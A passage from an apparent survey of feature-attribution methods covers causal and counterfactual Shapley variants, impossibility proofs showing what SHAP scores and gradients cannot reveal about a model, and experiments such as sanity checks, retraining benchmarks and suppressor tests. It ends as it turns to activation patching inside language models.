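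In a simulation, Jung and colleagues set the outcome to 3V₁ + 0.4V₂ + V₃ plus noise and used three different graphs. For each method, they measured the correlation between its ranking of the features and the true do-Shapley ranking, where 1 means the same ranking and −1 the reverse. Their estimates scored 0.8 to 1.0, while conditional Shapley values scored −0.74, −0.28 and 0.52. Conditional values can thus rank causes in nearly reverse order. But Jung and colleagues gave their method the correct graph, so the result doesn't show how well it works when the graph is uncertain.

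A correct graph may not be enough either, because the outcome under an intervention has to be calculated from data collected without intervening. This is possible if no feature is linked by hidden confounding to a variable it directly affects, whether directly or through a chain of such links. In Jung and colleagues' opening example, a subscription company has recorded how much each customer needs the product. In a similar simulation by Dillon and colleagues, need is hidden, so the condition fails for the discount. Shapley averaging cannot recover the missing information.

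Checking this for every set of features soon becomes impractical. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) proves that checking the interventions on single features is enough. It also reduces the number of evaluations needed to calculate the values. In the chain from income to savings to outcome, setting income makes no further difference once savings are set, so the two sets that contain savings need only one evaluation. With d features, the number of distinct evaluations ranges from about d for a simple chain to 2^d when every feature acts on the outcome separately. In the learned graphs the paper examined, the number was usually between these extremes.

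*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) assigns credit to the arrows in the causal graph instead of to features. An analyst can pass a new income value to savings while income's other effects still respond to the old value. A feature's score is the sum of its outgoing arrows' scores. This separates the pathways, but it requires the analyst to justify every arrow.

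### Observing the feature that is scored

Some prediction problems involve predicting a cause from its effects. In the breakfast example, neither glucose nor breakfast affects diabetes, so both have do-Shapley values of zero. Those values are causally correct, but they don't help a doctor who wants to know which measurement is informative.

Causal Shapley values have a different problem, because the model's output does depend on both entries. In the additive diabetes model, a 100 g breakfast has a causal value of −3.2, half its marginal value. This is the average over two orderings. If breakfast comes first in the ordering, its direct effect of −6.4 and its indirect effect of +6.4 through glucose cancel. If glucose comes first, only the direct effect of −6.4 remains.

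Martin and Haufe propose cc-Shapley values, short for "causal context", to remove this collider bias. They intervene on the other features but only observe the one they are scoring:

contribution of feature i = E[ Y | xᵢ, do(x_S) ] − E[ Y | do(x_S) ]

Setting glucose by intervention cuts it off from breakfast and diabetes, so it can no longer make them appear related. Breakfast then gets a score of zero, and glucose keeps its positive score. In a simulation with fasting patients, the misleading negative scores for a high body mass index also became positive.

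Martin and Haufe then generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each and measured how one feature's coefficient changed when they observed or intervened on a second feature. Where the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient a lot, but intervening on it left the coefficient unchanged. They also used measurements of eight proteins to predict the level of one called PKA. On its own, a high level of the protein PKC was weakly associated with more PKA. PKC's ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive.

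These results show that cc-Shapley values stay closer to the simple association between a feature and the outcome, which need not be causal. In the barometer example, with the needle and the air pressure as features, a low needle gets 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 when it comes first and 0 once the pressure is set. Its cc-Shapley value is the average, 0.25, while its do-Shapley value is 0. Because a cc-Shapley value can be positive for a feature that has no effect on the outcome, it doesn't meet the minimal demand on a causal explanation.

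cc-Shapley also gives up local accuracy. If savings affect both income and an outcome equal to x₂, the applicant's cc-Shapley values are 0.5 for income and 3 for savings, a total of 3.5. Martin and Haufe accept this because treating the scored feature differently from the others removes the bias.

Intrinsic causal contribution, proposed by a group led by Janzing, measures how much of the uncertainty about an outcome across a population, rather than for one person, comes from the part of each feature that its causes do not determine. Suppose the variance of income is 4, savings equal half of income plus independent noise with variance 3, and the outcome equals savings. The variance of the outcome is 0.25 × 4 + 3 = 4, of which income contributes 1 and savings contribute 3. If income exactly copied another variable in the graph, its contribution would be zero, even though changing it would still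 change the outcome.

### What would have happened in this case

The averages so far cover many people, but the question may be about only one. The applicant has savings of 3, and their income of 2 accounts for 1 of that. The other 2 must have come from something else, such as thrift. If their income had been average, their savings would probably have been 2, not 0. This is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened in a particular case. We get it by working out the background circumstances of the case and keeping them fixed while changing a feature.

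Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, build Shapley values from such statements. For each set of features, they compare the actual outcome with the outcome the same case would have had if those features had taken their values from another, randomly chosen case. They then average over feature orders as usual. The scores for the linear chain are again (0.5, 2.5), but the method's scores can differ from causal Shapley values when features interact.

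They want an explanation to have three properties:

- **Causal admissibility:** a feature gets zero if changing it could not have changed the outcome in any situation consistent with what was observed.
- **Explanatory power:** a feature gets a non-zero score whenever some admissible method would give it one. This rules out giving every feature zero.
- **Normality:** of two causes with the same effect, the more unusual gets the higher score. Lightning explains a forest fire better than oxygen does.

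Lee and colleagues prove that their values satisfy all three, although explanatory power holds only outside a negligible set of causal systems. They tested the method on coloured images of handwritten digits in which every zero was white, so changing a zero's hue had no effect. One classifier used colour and another received only greyscale images. Conditional values were the same for both classifiers. Interventional values differed between the two, but still gave hue a non-zero score for the colour classifier on zeros, because they average over digits that have a colour. The counterfactual scores for hue on zeros were consistent with 0.

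The second test used photographs of faces and two classifiers that detect an open mouth, one trained on data reweighted so that smiling and open mouths were unrelated. With 20 photographs for each combination of smile and mouth, the counterfactual scores for smiling differed in sign between the classifiers where Lee and colleagues expected them to. The other two kinds of score generally did not distinguish the classifiers. In both tests, Lee and colleagues judged the scores by what they expected from each classifier's training, which is a reasonable standard for the white zeros but a less certain one for the faces.

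Data seldom determine the background circumstances of a single case, so even experiments on the features may give only a range for a counterfactual score. Lee and colleagues report such ranges for the digits and describe scalability as an open problem.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* also objects that causal Shapley values do not account for which pathway was active. In its example, a bank rejects all women outright and checks credit only for men. Alice has bad credit, but the bank rejects her without checking it. Suppose gender and credit are independent and each is favourable for half of applicants. The approval rate is then 1/4, and causal Shapley values give −1/8 to gender and −1/8 to credit. The counterfactual values of Lee and colleagues are the same. The bank approves only men with good credit, and this rule is symmetric in gender and credit,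 so no method that uses only the rule can determine which the bank checked first. Attributing Alice's rejection to her gender alone requires a record of the bank's procedure.

### Where the graph comes from

Every variant so far takes the graph as given. Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to learn it from the data in *Causal SHAP*. They first run the PC algorithm, which starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link whenever a statistical test finds the pair independent given some of the others. The algorithm then assigns directions to as many of the remaining links as the pattern of independence allows. A second algorithm estimates the strength of the effects. Causal SHAP weights each feature's Shapley value by the feature's estimated total effect on the outcome, then rescales the results to sum to the prediction minus the average prediction.

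In a simulation, smoking and stress raised both lung cancer risk and coffee drinking, and coffee had no effect on cancer. Causal SHAP gave coffee a score of 0, while Kernel SHAP gave it 1.95. The benchmark for smoking and stress was SHAP applied to a model without coffee. The typical error, calculated from the published scores, was about 0.09 for Causal SHAP and 1.4 for Kernel SHAP. The PC algorithm had recovered the correct graph from clean data with no hidden variables.

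On medical data, where the true graph is unknown, the advantage nearly disappeared. Ng and colleagues added features to a model in order of importance and measured how well it distinguished patients with the disease from those without it.

| Method | Irritable bowel syndrome | Colorectal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal SHAP | 0.859 ± 0.023 | 0.627 ± 0.019 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.855 ± 0.028 | 0.626 ± 0.015 |
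| Asymmetric values, learned graph | 0.823 ± 0.036 | 0.618 ± 0.017 |

The differences between the first two rows are much smaller than the spread over five runs. The test also rewards features that help the model predict, whether or not they cause the disease, so a higher score would not have been evidence of a better causal explanation.

The rescaling step can also reverse the signs of the attributions. Suppose two features have Shapley values of +3 and −2 and causal weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The weighted scores are 0.6 and −1.6, which sum to −1, but the prediction is 1 above the average. Rescaling therefore multiplies both scores by −1, giving −0.6 and 1.6. These scores are locally accurate, but each has the opposite sign to the feature's original Shapley value.

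Even in the simplest case, learning the graph from data also cannot settle the direction of an arrow without further assumptions. If income affects savings and savings affect the outcome, income and the outcome are independent once savings are known. The same is true if savings affect both income and the outcome. The PC algorithm would therefore leave the arrow between income and savings undirected, although the causal score for income is 0.5 if income affects savings and 0 if savings affect income. Martin and Haufe recovered directions in their linear simulations with an algorithm that assumes the noise is not normally distributed. That assumption suited their simulated data, but someone with real data would have to justify it.

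### How far partial knowledge goes

Defenders of these methods reply that they don't require the whole graph. Frye and colleagues assumed only that four census features come before the other eight, which few people would dispute. Heskes and colleagues ask users to put groups of features in causal order and to state, for each group, whether the correlations inside it come from hidden common causes or from mutual influence. *shapr* implements both approaches. By comparison, *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* notes that do-Shapley values require a full graph.

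The reply is partly right. Knowing that the season affects the weather, and not the reverse, rules out some explanations of bike hire, even if we don't know how humidity fits in. But a causal order gives only the possible direction of an effect, not whether the effect exists. The method of Heskes and colleagues allows for hidden confounding within a group of features, but it treats the association between an earlier group and a later one as causal. If poor health lowers both income and savings, income's score will be too large even though income is correctly placed before savings. Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal knowledge would cancel the benefits of their method, and they want a domain expert to verify what the analyst supplies.

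### What the averaging adds

Even if the graph is right and the effects can be calculated, reporting the scores still has to be compared with reporting the effects themselves. In the chain, income's causal Shapley value is 0.5, the average of its effect when savings can respond (1) and its effect when they are already set (0). Income's asymmetric value of 1 equals its total effect, but only because it comes first in the order.

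Averaging is more useful when causes overlap. In an example from Lee and colleagues, rain and a sprinkler both wet the grass, and it stays wet if only one of them is taken away. Removing one cause at a time therefore identifies neither as a cause, while a Shapley average gives each a share. For two causes, saying that either would have been enough is more informative than giving two equal scores, but with many features there are too many combinations to read, so some summary is necessary.

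The theorem by Witter and colleagues weakens the case for reporting only the average. It shows that do-Shapley values can be calculated from observational data only if the effect of setting each feature alone can be calculated too, so anyone who can produce the scores can also report those effects. The effects won't sum to the outcome, so someone who has to divide a fixed total, such as a loss shared between several causes, will need a rule like Shapley's. But an applicant deciding whether to work longer hours needs only the effect of income.

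## Proofs of what attributions cannot reveal about a model

An applicant who sees a positive score for income may want to know whether the bank's estimate would rise if the form showed a little more income. In several of the small models above, inferring the answer from the score leads to the wrong conclusion. Those models were chosen to make a point, so they don't establish whether such models are rare or whether a careful reader could learn to recognise them from the scores. Impossibility proofs show when neither is true. The proofs below concern a single finished model with exactly computed scores, whereas the theorem by Caraker and colleagues was about rankings that change when someone retrains a model.

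### Guessing the model's behaviour from a score

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study how a model's output responds when one feature moves within a distance δ of its actual value and the other inputs stay fixed. They call this counterfactual model behaviour.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete (another term for locally accurate) and linear. A method is linear if, in an additive model, it gives each feature the score it would get if that feature's own function were the whole model. Marginal Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional Shapley values, but their proof doesn't cover them.

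They treat reading a score as a hypothesis test. Suppose a user sees only the scores and has to decide between two descriptions of the model, such as "the output rises with income near this applicant's value" and "the output falls". Call "rises" the null hypothesis. The user follows some rule that turns the scores into a probability of rejecting it. The rule has to work for every model in the class, so two worst cases measure its quality:

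- Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models in which the output rises, that the user correctly keeps the null hypothesis.
- Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models in which the output falls, that the user correctly rejects it.

A perfect rule would score 1 on both. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 and 0.5, and always rejecting gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Any rule that ignores the scores and rejects with a fixed probability has a specificity of exactly one minus its sensitivity. The theorem states that for every rule based on complete and linear scores,

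specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

In the worst case, then, no way of reading the scores is better than ignoring them.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline must have some weight more than δ from that value. A single past applicant with a clearly different income satisfies the baseline condition. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to include functions that behave in either of the two ways near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks meet this condition because they can reproduce any piecewise linear function. Linear models don't meet it, and their scores do reveal how the output responds.

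### Bending the model away from the input

The proof works by building models that the scores can't tell apart. Take one feature with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, and let the neighbourhood run from 0.9 to 1.1. Here are two models, with straight lines between the listed points:

| Feature value | Output of the rising model | Output of the falling model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
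| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 1 (input) | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

With only one feature, completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0), so both models get +0.5. Raising the output at 0 from 0.5 to 4, without changing anything between 0.9 and 1.1, gives both a score of −3 instead. Adjusting the output at 0 in this way can produce any score for either kind of behaviour.

Suppose a rule rejects the null hypothesis "rises" with probability p when it receives a score of +0.5. The rising and falling models both get this score. The rule therefore keeps the null hypothesis for the rising model with probability 1 − p, so its specificity is at most 1 − p. It rejects the null hypothesis for the falling model with probability p, so its sensitivity is at most p. Its sensitivity and specificity therefore add up to at most 1.

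For a model with many inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues use functions that depend only on the feature being scored. Linearity then reduces the problem to the one-feature case. If the baseline is a dataset, they adjust the function outside the neighbourhood until its average over the data produces the score they want. This can require an extreme model. For example, if only one of 1,000 background records lies outside the neighbourhood, the output for that record must change by 1,000 points to move the score by 1. With a single distant baseline, as in the table, the models are quite ordinary.

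The models in the proof are additive. Additive models were the favourable case earlier, but predicting the effect of a change still required the scores of two applicants. A single score gives only the difference from the baseline, and the function can vary in any way between the baseline and the input.

The theorem is also consistent with the earlier guarantee that a non-zero marginal Shapley value implies some effect of the input on the output. In the falling model, resetting the feature from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 0.5, which matches the score. But we cannot infer from this how the output changes between 0.9 and 1.1.

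In a study of cancer trials cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patients' relative risk over time. Bilodeau and colleagues prove in two corollaries that, for a rich enough class of models, attributions can't reliably show whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, or whether the output responds at all to a feature such as a watermark on an X-ray. Fokkema and colleagues had already proved that continuous attribution methods can give wrong advice for inputs near a decision boundary, but the newer theorem applies at any input.

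### A wrong sign in a simple family

Bilodeau and colleagues also study a family of models too simple for the main theorem, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is fixed and only a varies. Take n = 2 and a = 0.75, with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0:

f(x) = 0.75x² − x

The output is 0 at the baseline and −0.25 at the input, so any complete method gives x a score of −0.25. This score reflects only the difference between those two outputs. The slope is 1.5x − 1, so the function falls until x reaches two-thirds and then rises, with a slope of +0.5 at the input. A user who lowered x slightly, expecting the output to rise because the score is negative, would make it fall further. Raising x from 1 to 1.1 would increase the output from −0.25 to about −0.19.

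How often this happens depends on which models one expects to encounter. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if *a* follows a standard normal distribution and the average of xⁿ under the baseline distribution lies between 1/2 and 1, the score and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs with a probability between 0.25 and 0.5.

The proof also assumes that the baseline has mean zero, an important condition that is missing from the published statement. With n = 2 and a baseline that is equally often −0.8 and 0.8, the signs disagree for about 31% of models. With a single baseline of 0, they disagree for 15%, and with a single baseline of 0.8, for only 2%, even though 0.8² = 0.64 is within the stated range. The last baseline is close to the input, so the function has less room to change direction between them. The result shows that wrong signs needn't be rare even among very simple models, but the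 figure of a quarter isn't an estimate for trained models, because their coefficients aren't drawn at random.

### What a slope can rule out

Bilodeau and colleagues consider how to distinguish models whose output barely responds to a feature from models whose output responds clearly. They show that a rule based on the plain gradient does this correctly if the changes to the feature are small enough, while complete and linear scores still fail.

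How small a distance is "small enough" depends on the model, though. The distance is chosen in the proof after the function is given, using the definition of a slope, so a user who has only the gradient doesn't know it. For example, a function can be flat at £24,000 and climb steeply from £24,001.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) generalize this by asking how many models an explanation rules out. They start with the class of models that the user considers possible. Seeing the prediction narrows this class to the models that give the same output for this input, and seeing the explanation narrows it further to those that would have received the same explanation.

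An explanation can rule out some models and still be of no use to the user. For example, a decision tree with at most three levels of splits has constant output within each region, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A gradient of zero rules out trees with a split exactly at the applicant's values, but the split could still be a penny away.

Günther and colleagues therefore draw a random sample of other inputs and list the combinations of outputs that the remaining models could give for them. An explanation is informative if it has a positive probability of ruling out a combination that the prediction alone left possible. It is uninformative if that probability is zero for every sample size.

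For linear models, gradients are as informative as possible, because the slope and one prediction determine the whole function. If the function may also have smooth wiggles, however small, the gradient becomes completely uninformative. We can give a differentiable function any slope at a point by changing it only in a tiny region around that point. Sampled inputs almost surely lie outside a small enough region, so the gradient doesn't rule out any outputs the function could otherwise have given for them.

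The same argument works for all differentiable functions, all polynomials and even all continuously differentiable functions with a limit on steepness, because the slope can still change abruptly. Gradients become informative when the rate of change of the slope is limited too. If the slope at the input is 2 and can change by at most 4 per unit, then the output must keep rising for at least half a unit, and the user can rule out every model whose output falls there. Gradients are also informative for polynomials with limits on their degree and coefficients, because their slopes can't change arbitrarily fast.

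### SHAP scores and deep trees

Marginal SHAP scores depend on the model's output far from the input, but outputs for points that share no feature value with the input affect the scores only through the model's overall average. Consider a model with two inputs, income and age. The scores for an applicant use the model's output for the applicant, for people with the applicant's income and any age, and for people with the applicant's age and any income. Everyone else's output matters only through the overall average.

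Günther and colleagues prove that, when features are continuous, marginal SHAP scores are completely uninformative over all decision trees. A random sample will almost surely contain nobody with exactly the applicant's income or age. A deep enough tree can therefore put each sampled person in a tiny region of their own, give them any output, and use its other regions to keep the applicant's scores unchanged. The scores are also uninformative over additive models built from such trees, even though SHAP recovers the separate functions of an additive model exactly.

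The results for gradients and SHAP still hold even if the user gets explanations for any finite number of people, because the tree can accommodate each of them in the same way.

An explanation can be informative if the tree's depth is limited. A tree with at most K levels of splits has at most 2^K regions, so it can give at most 2^K different outputs. If the outputs for the sampled people require all of these regions, the tree has none left for adjusting the applicant's attribution scores. Some combinations of outputs are then incompatible with those scores.

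This success is modest because scores count as informative if they exclude anything, even if they don't answer the user's question. Many applied models also add up hundreds of small trees. The sum can be equivalent to one very deep tree, so it can exceed a useful depth limit even when each small tree is shallow.

Some other explanations are informative without any limit on depth. If software reports the closest input that would receive a different decision, every input closer than that must receive the same decision as the applicant. This inference requires a guarantee that the reported input is the closest, which the usual search methods don't provide. For SHAP and gradients, Günther and colleagues conclude that the user needs extra information about how simple or stable the model is, such as the direct checks in the group's explanation cards.

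### Credit for an input that the decision did not need

The results for deep trees rely on continuous features. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, find a different failure in models with yes-or-no features. They take their definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the applicant's values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is irreducible if dropping any feature would remove that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

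One of their functions can serve as a rule for loans. If the applicant has a job, the bank approves the loan when the income is high enough. If the applicant has no job, it approves the loan when there is a guarantor. The bank therefore refuses an applicant with a job, a low income and a guarantor. The job and the low income are sufficient for the refusal, and the guarantor is irrelevant because the bank considers guarantors only for people without jobs.

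If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, and all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the average output is 1/2. The Shapley values are −1/4 for the job, −3/8 for the income and +1/8 for the guarantor. The guarantor's value is positive because having one raises the approval rate from 1/2 to 3/4 when nothing else is known. That increase comes entirely from applicants without jobs.

The dummy axiom doesn't prevent this, because the rule uses the guarantor entry for some applicants. The choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values doesn't matter either, because the two are equal when the features are independent. The score of +1/8 still meets the minimum requirement for a causal explanation of the model, since adding a guarantor would change the output for an unemployed applicant without one, but it gives this applicant no information about the refusal.

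Shapley values can also rank features wrongly. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that for any number of features above three, some function and input give an irrelevant feature the largest absolute score. Its four-feature example outputs 1 when the fourth feature is present and exactly one of the other three is absent. When all four are present, the output is 0 and would stay 0 if the fourth were removed. Yet the fourth feature gets a score of 0.17, while the other three get −0.12 each.

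These proofs show that such functions exist, but not that they are common. With four features, at least 249 of the 65,536 possible functions give an irrelevant feature a non-zero score for some input. Huang and Marques-Silva describe this lower bound as loose, and when they searched through small functions, they found that the problems were far from rare. Their *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) extends the counterexamples to features with more than two values and models with more than two classes.

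### Whether another value function would help

An even smaller example comes from Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*. One member of their family of functions has these outputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the input (1, 1), x₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 1 whatever the value of x₂, while changing x₁ to 0 would raise the output to 3. If all four possible inputs are equally common, the average output is 0, and the Shapley values are 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. All the credit goes to x₂, even though changing it alone would not affect the output.

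The cause is the same as in the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. The outputs in the first two rows determine the scores, and one can choose them freely without changing the outputs when x₁ is 1. *Explainability is Not a Game* uses the same freedom in a decision tree that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student takes up. The tree predicts one activity for every honours student, and one can choose its predictions for everyone else so that honours status gets a score of zero.

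Marques-Silva and colleagues blame this on the value function rather than Shapley's averaging rule, because the value function averages the model's output over inputs that have nothing to do with the prediction. They also reject single baselines. In the example, a baseline of (0, 0) gives scores of 2 and 4, so x₂ still gets the larger share.

A value function based on sufficiency would remove the error. Its value v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise. The scores in the table's example become 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. In the loan example, the job and the income get 1/2 each and the guarantor gets 0. An irrelevant feature always gets 0, because adding it never makes an insufficient set sufficient.

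However, the scores no longer divide up the prediction in its own units, and instead sum to 1 for every applicant. They can also be uninformative. If every feature affects the output at least slightly, only the full set of features guarantees the exact output, so all features get equal scores. Marques-Silva and colleagues ease this problem by letting users define when two outputs are close enough to count as the same, but this adds another choice.

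Huang and Marques-Silva doubted in 2023 that anyone could compute a corrected score efficiently. For one class of logical circuits, ordinary Shapley values can be computed quickly, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. Computing a score that is zero exactly for irrelevant features would also decide relevance, so a fast algorithm for it would imply that P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* identifies families of classifiers for which a corrected score can be computed efficiently, and proposes changes to existing software that remove some of the errors with little overhead. Work on such scores continues with nuSHAP, a method Marques-Silva presented in the 2026 talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*.

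### How far the proofs reach

All these results depend on what the user already knows about the model. Bilodeau and colleagues' main theorem is a worst-case result, so one pair of models with the same scores and opposite behaviour is enough to prove it. But training doesn't pick models at random from everything a network could represent. If it tends to produce smooth, simple functions, the scores may be a better guide than the theorem suggests. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theory doesn't rule this out, and they ran experiments on trained networks to test the possibility.

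Günther and colleagues use a similarly strict definition. They call an explanation uninformative if it doesn't let the user rule out any behaviour with certainty, even though it could still make some behaviour less likely. A user who thinks gentle curves are more likely than sudden jumps could reasonably learn something from a slope. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic reasoning to future work and accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs.

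Still, any justification for believing that a model is simple has to come from how the model was built or from tests on it. The attribution scores can't justify that belief, because the proofs show that complicated models can produce the same scores as simple ones.

Limited knowledge of a model is sometimes enough for an attribution to reveal the direction of a feature's effect. Suppose a bank builds its model so that the output either never falls or never rises as income increases, whatever the other entries are, but doesn't disclose which. If the baseline income is below the applicant's, all nonzero comparisons in the Shapley average have the same sign, as do all nonzero slopes in Integrated Gradients. A positive score then means that income raises the output, and a negative score means that it lowers it. The sign is unreliable if some baseline incomes are above the applicant's and others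 below, because the comparisons can then cancel. Even with a suitable baseline, the score doesn't show whether the output still responds to income at the applicant's level or stopped responding at a lower one.

### Running the model instead

Anyone who can run the model can often find out without an attribution whether its output responds to a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple procedure for this. The user draws random values of the feature within the range of interest, runs the model on each, and reports a response if any output is higher than the original. If the model doesn't respond, the procedure never reports a response, so its specificity is 1.

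Its sensitivity depends on how steep the model can be. Suppose that somewhere in a range of length δ the output rises by at least ε, and that it can change by at most L per unit. The output can't drop back to its original level at once, so it stays higher over a stretch of length 2ε/L around that point. Each random value falls in this stretch with probability 2ε/(Lδ), and after n runs

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

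In their example, the user wants to detect a change of 0.01 in the output when the features change by up to 0.05, and L is 1. The probability per run is 0.4 for a single feature, so five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. If all ten features in the example, such as the pixels of a watermark, must change together to produce a response, the probability per run falls to 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. They report that roughly 20,000 runs give over 90% sensitivity, but the formula gives about 22,000 runs for 90%.

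The formula gives too few runs when the output peaks at the edge of the range. Half of the stretch then lies outside the range, and a single feature needs 11 runs instead of five. With ten features and a peak at the edge of every feature's range, the number of runs can be about 1,000 times as large as the formula gives. Even without that problem, 20 features would need around 200 million runs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that in the worst case no procedure that relies on querying the model can avoid this exponential growth.

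The amount of computation needed for ten features is not unusual. To estimate SHAP scores on tabular data, Bilodeau and colleagues combined 100 background records with 500 subsets of features, for a total of about 50,000 model inputs per explanation.

Direct testing also requires assuming a limit on the model's steepness, because otherwise a narrow spike could lie between the sampled values. The same assumption doesn't make the attribution scores reliable, because the impossibility proof also holds for models of limited steepness. The applicant's question concerns only income, so the bank can answer it by rerunning the model with a few different incomes and the rest of the form unchanged.

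## Experiments that compare attributions with interventions

Attributions may predict the effects of interventions better in trained networks than in the models constructed for the impossibility proofs. Researchers can test this by changing an input, rerunning the network and checking whether the attribution scores predicted the change in output. They can also intervene on the internal parts of a network, where gradients can approximate the effects of a very large number of separate interventions with far less computation.

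### Changing one input at a time

Bilodeau and colleagues followed their worst-case theorem with a test on eight datasets. Five were tables of data on wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in bacteria and abalone age. The other three contained images of handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects. They trained ten networks per dataset and drew 20 test inputs. To measure a feature's true effect, they made 20 copies of an input, moved the feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on each copy.

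They then tried to predict the results from the attributions. If a feature's score was above a threshold, they predicted that raising the feature would increase the output. If the score's absolute value was above a threshold, they predicted that the output would be unusually sensitive to the feature. They repeated this with 40 thresholds and plotted correct detections against false alarms.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. On tabular data, plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to random guessing. This is not very surprising, because the features were single pixels, and slightly changing one pixel hardly affects a network's output.

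The prediction rule probably explains part of the poor result for direction. The earlier model adds 3 points for every £1,000 of savings, and the average applicant has £4,000. An applicant with £1,000 gets a SHAP score of −9, although more savings would raise the output. If applicants are equally often above and below the average, the sign of the SHAP score gives the right direction only half the time, even for this simple model. Dividing the SHAP score by the difference between the applicant's savings and the average, keeping its sign, would give the right direction every time.

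The results for Integrated Gradients fit this explanation. A baseline of zeros, the average input after rescaling, generally did worse than a baseline with every feature at its minimum, which no input can fall below. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against reading the sign and size of a raw score as a forecast, as people often do, but weaker evidence that the scores contain no information about the network.

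### Sanity checks and retraining

Earlier experiments on images tested a weaker requirement. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps of important pixels depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. Maps from plain gradients changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals during the backward pass, stayed almost the same when the later layers were random. Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of the object, partly because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline.

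Sundararajan and Taly replied that the Integrated Gradients maps from trained and random networks looked similar because the comparison ignored the signs of the scores and counted pixels equal to the baseline, which always score zero. Once they corrected for both, the maps were uncorrelated. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) later showed that completely uninformative maps can do well on the randomisation test. Passing the test is therefore only weak evidence for a method, though a method that fails it has a serious problem.

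Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) tried to measure accuracy more directly in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Blanking out the pixels that a method ranks highest usually ruins a prediction, but perhaps only because the network has never seen images with missing pixels. They therefore blanked out the pixels in the training images too and trained a new network from scratch, which should do badly if the pixels were important. Removing the pixels chosen by gradients or Integrated Gradients lowered the new network's accuracy no more than removing random ones. Only some methods that combine many noisy gradients chose pixels whose removal lowered it more.

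Retraining produces a different network, which may rely on different inputs. Suppose two inputs always agree and a model uses only the first. A correct attribution gives the first all the credit, but if that input is removed, a new model will learn to use the second with no loss of accuracy. The benchmark would then count the correct attribution as a failure. The shape of the blanked-out area can also reveal what the image contains, as Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found. Their alternative fills the area with values estimated from neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, and tests the original network without retraining.

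### Suppressors

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark of small generated images, so they knew which pixels were related to the class. They generated the images from a pattern that depended on the class and a distracting pattern that did not. Some pixels contained only the distracting pattern. These pixels, called suppressors, are unrelated to the class but help a model cancel noise in other pixels. Most of the methods they tested, including SHAP and LIME, could not distinguish suppressors from pixels related to the class.

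In a two-pixel example, x₁ is the signal plus glare and x₂ is the glare alone. The best model is x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal exactly. If x₂ is 3 units brighter than average, its marginal Shapley value and its Integrated Gradients score against an average image are both −3. The benchmark counts these scores as errors because glare is unrelated to the class. But changing x₂ from its average to its actual value changes the model's output by exactly −3.

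The benchmark therefore tests whether the highlighted features are associated with the outcome, which matches neither of the two causal readings. A radiologist searching for signs of disease would want a method that passes this test, while an engineer checking what the model responds to would want one that highlights the suppressor. Wilming and colleagues derived some of these results mathematically in 2023 and found one Shapley calculation that gave the suppressor no credit. Martin and Haufe point out that this zero credit holds only for that example and one particular approximation.

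### Patching the inside of a language model

A language model processes text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns every possible next token a raw score called a logit. Its many small components include attention heads, which move information from one token to another, and neurons, which transform the information at each token. The numbers a component produces are called its activations. Anyone with a copy of the model can overwrite these activations, which makes them unusually good subjects for causal experiments.

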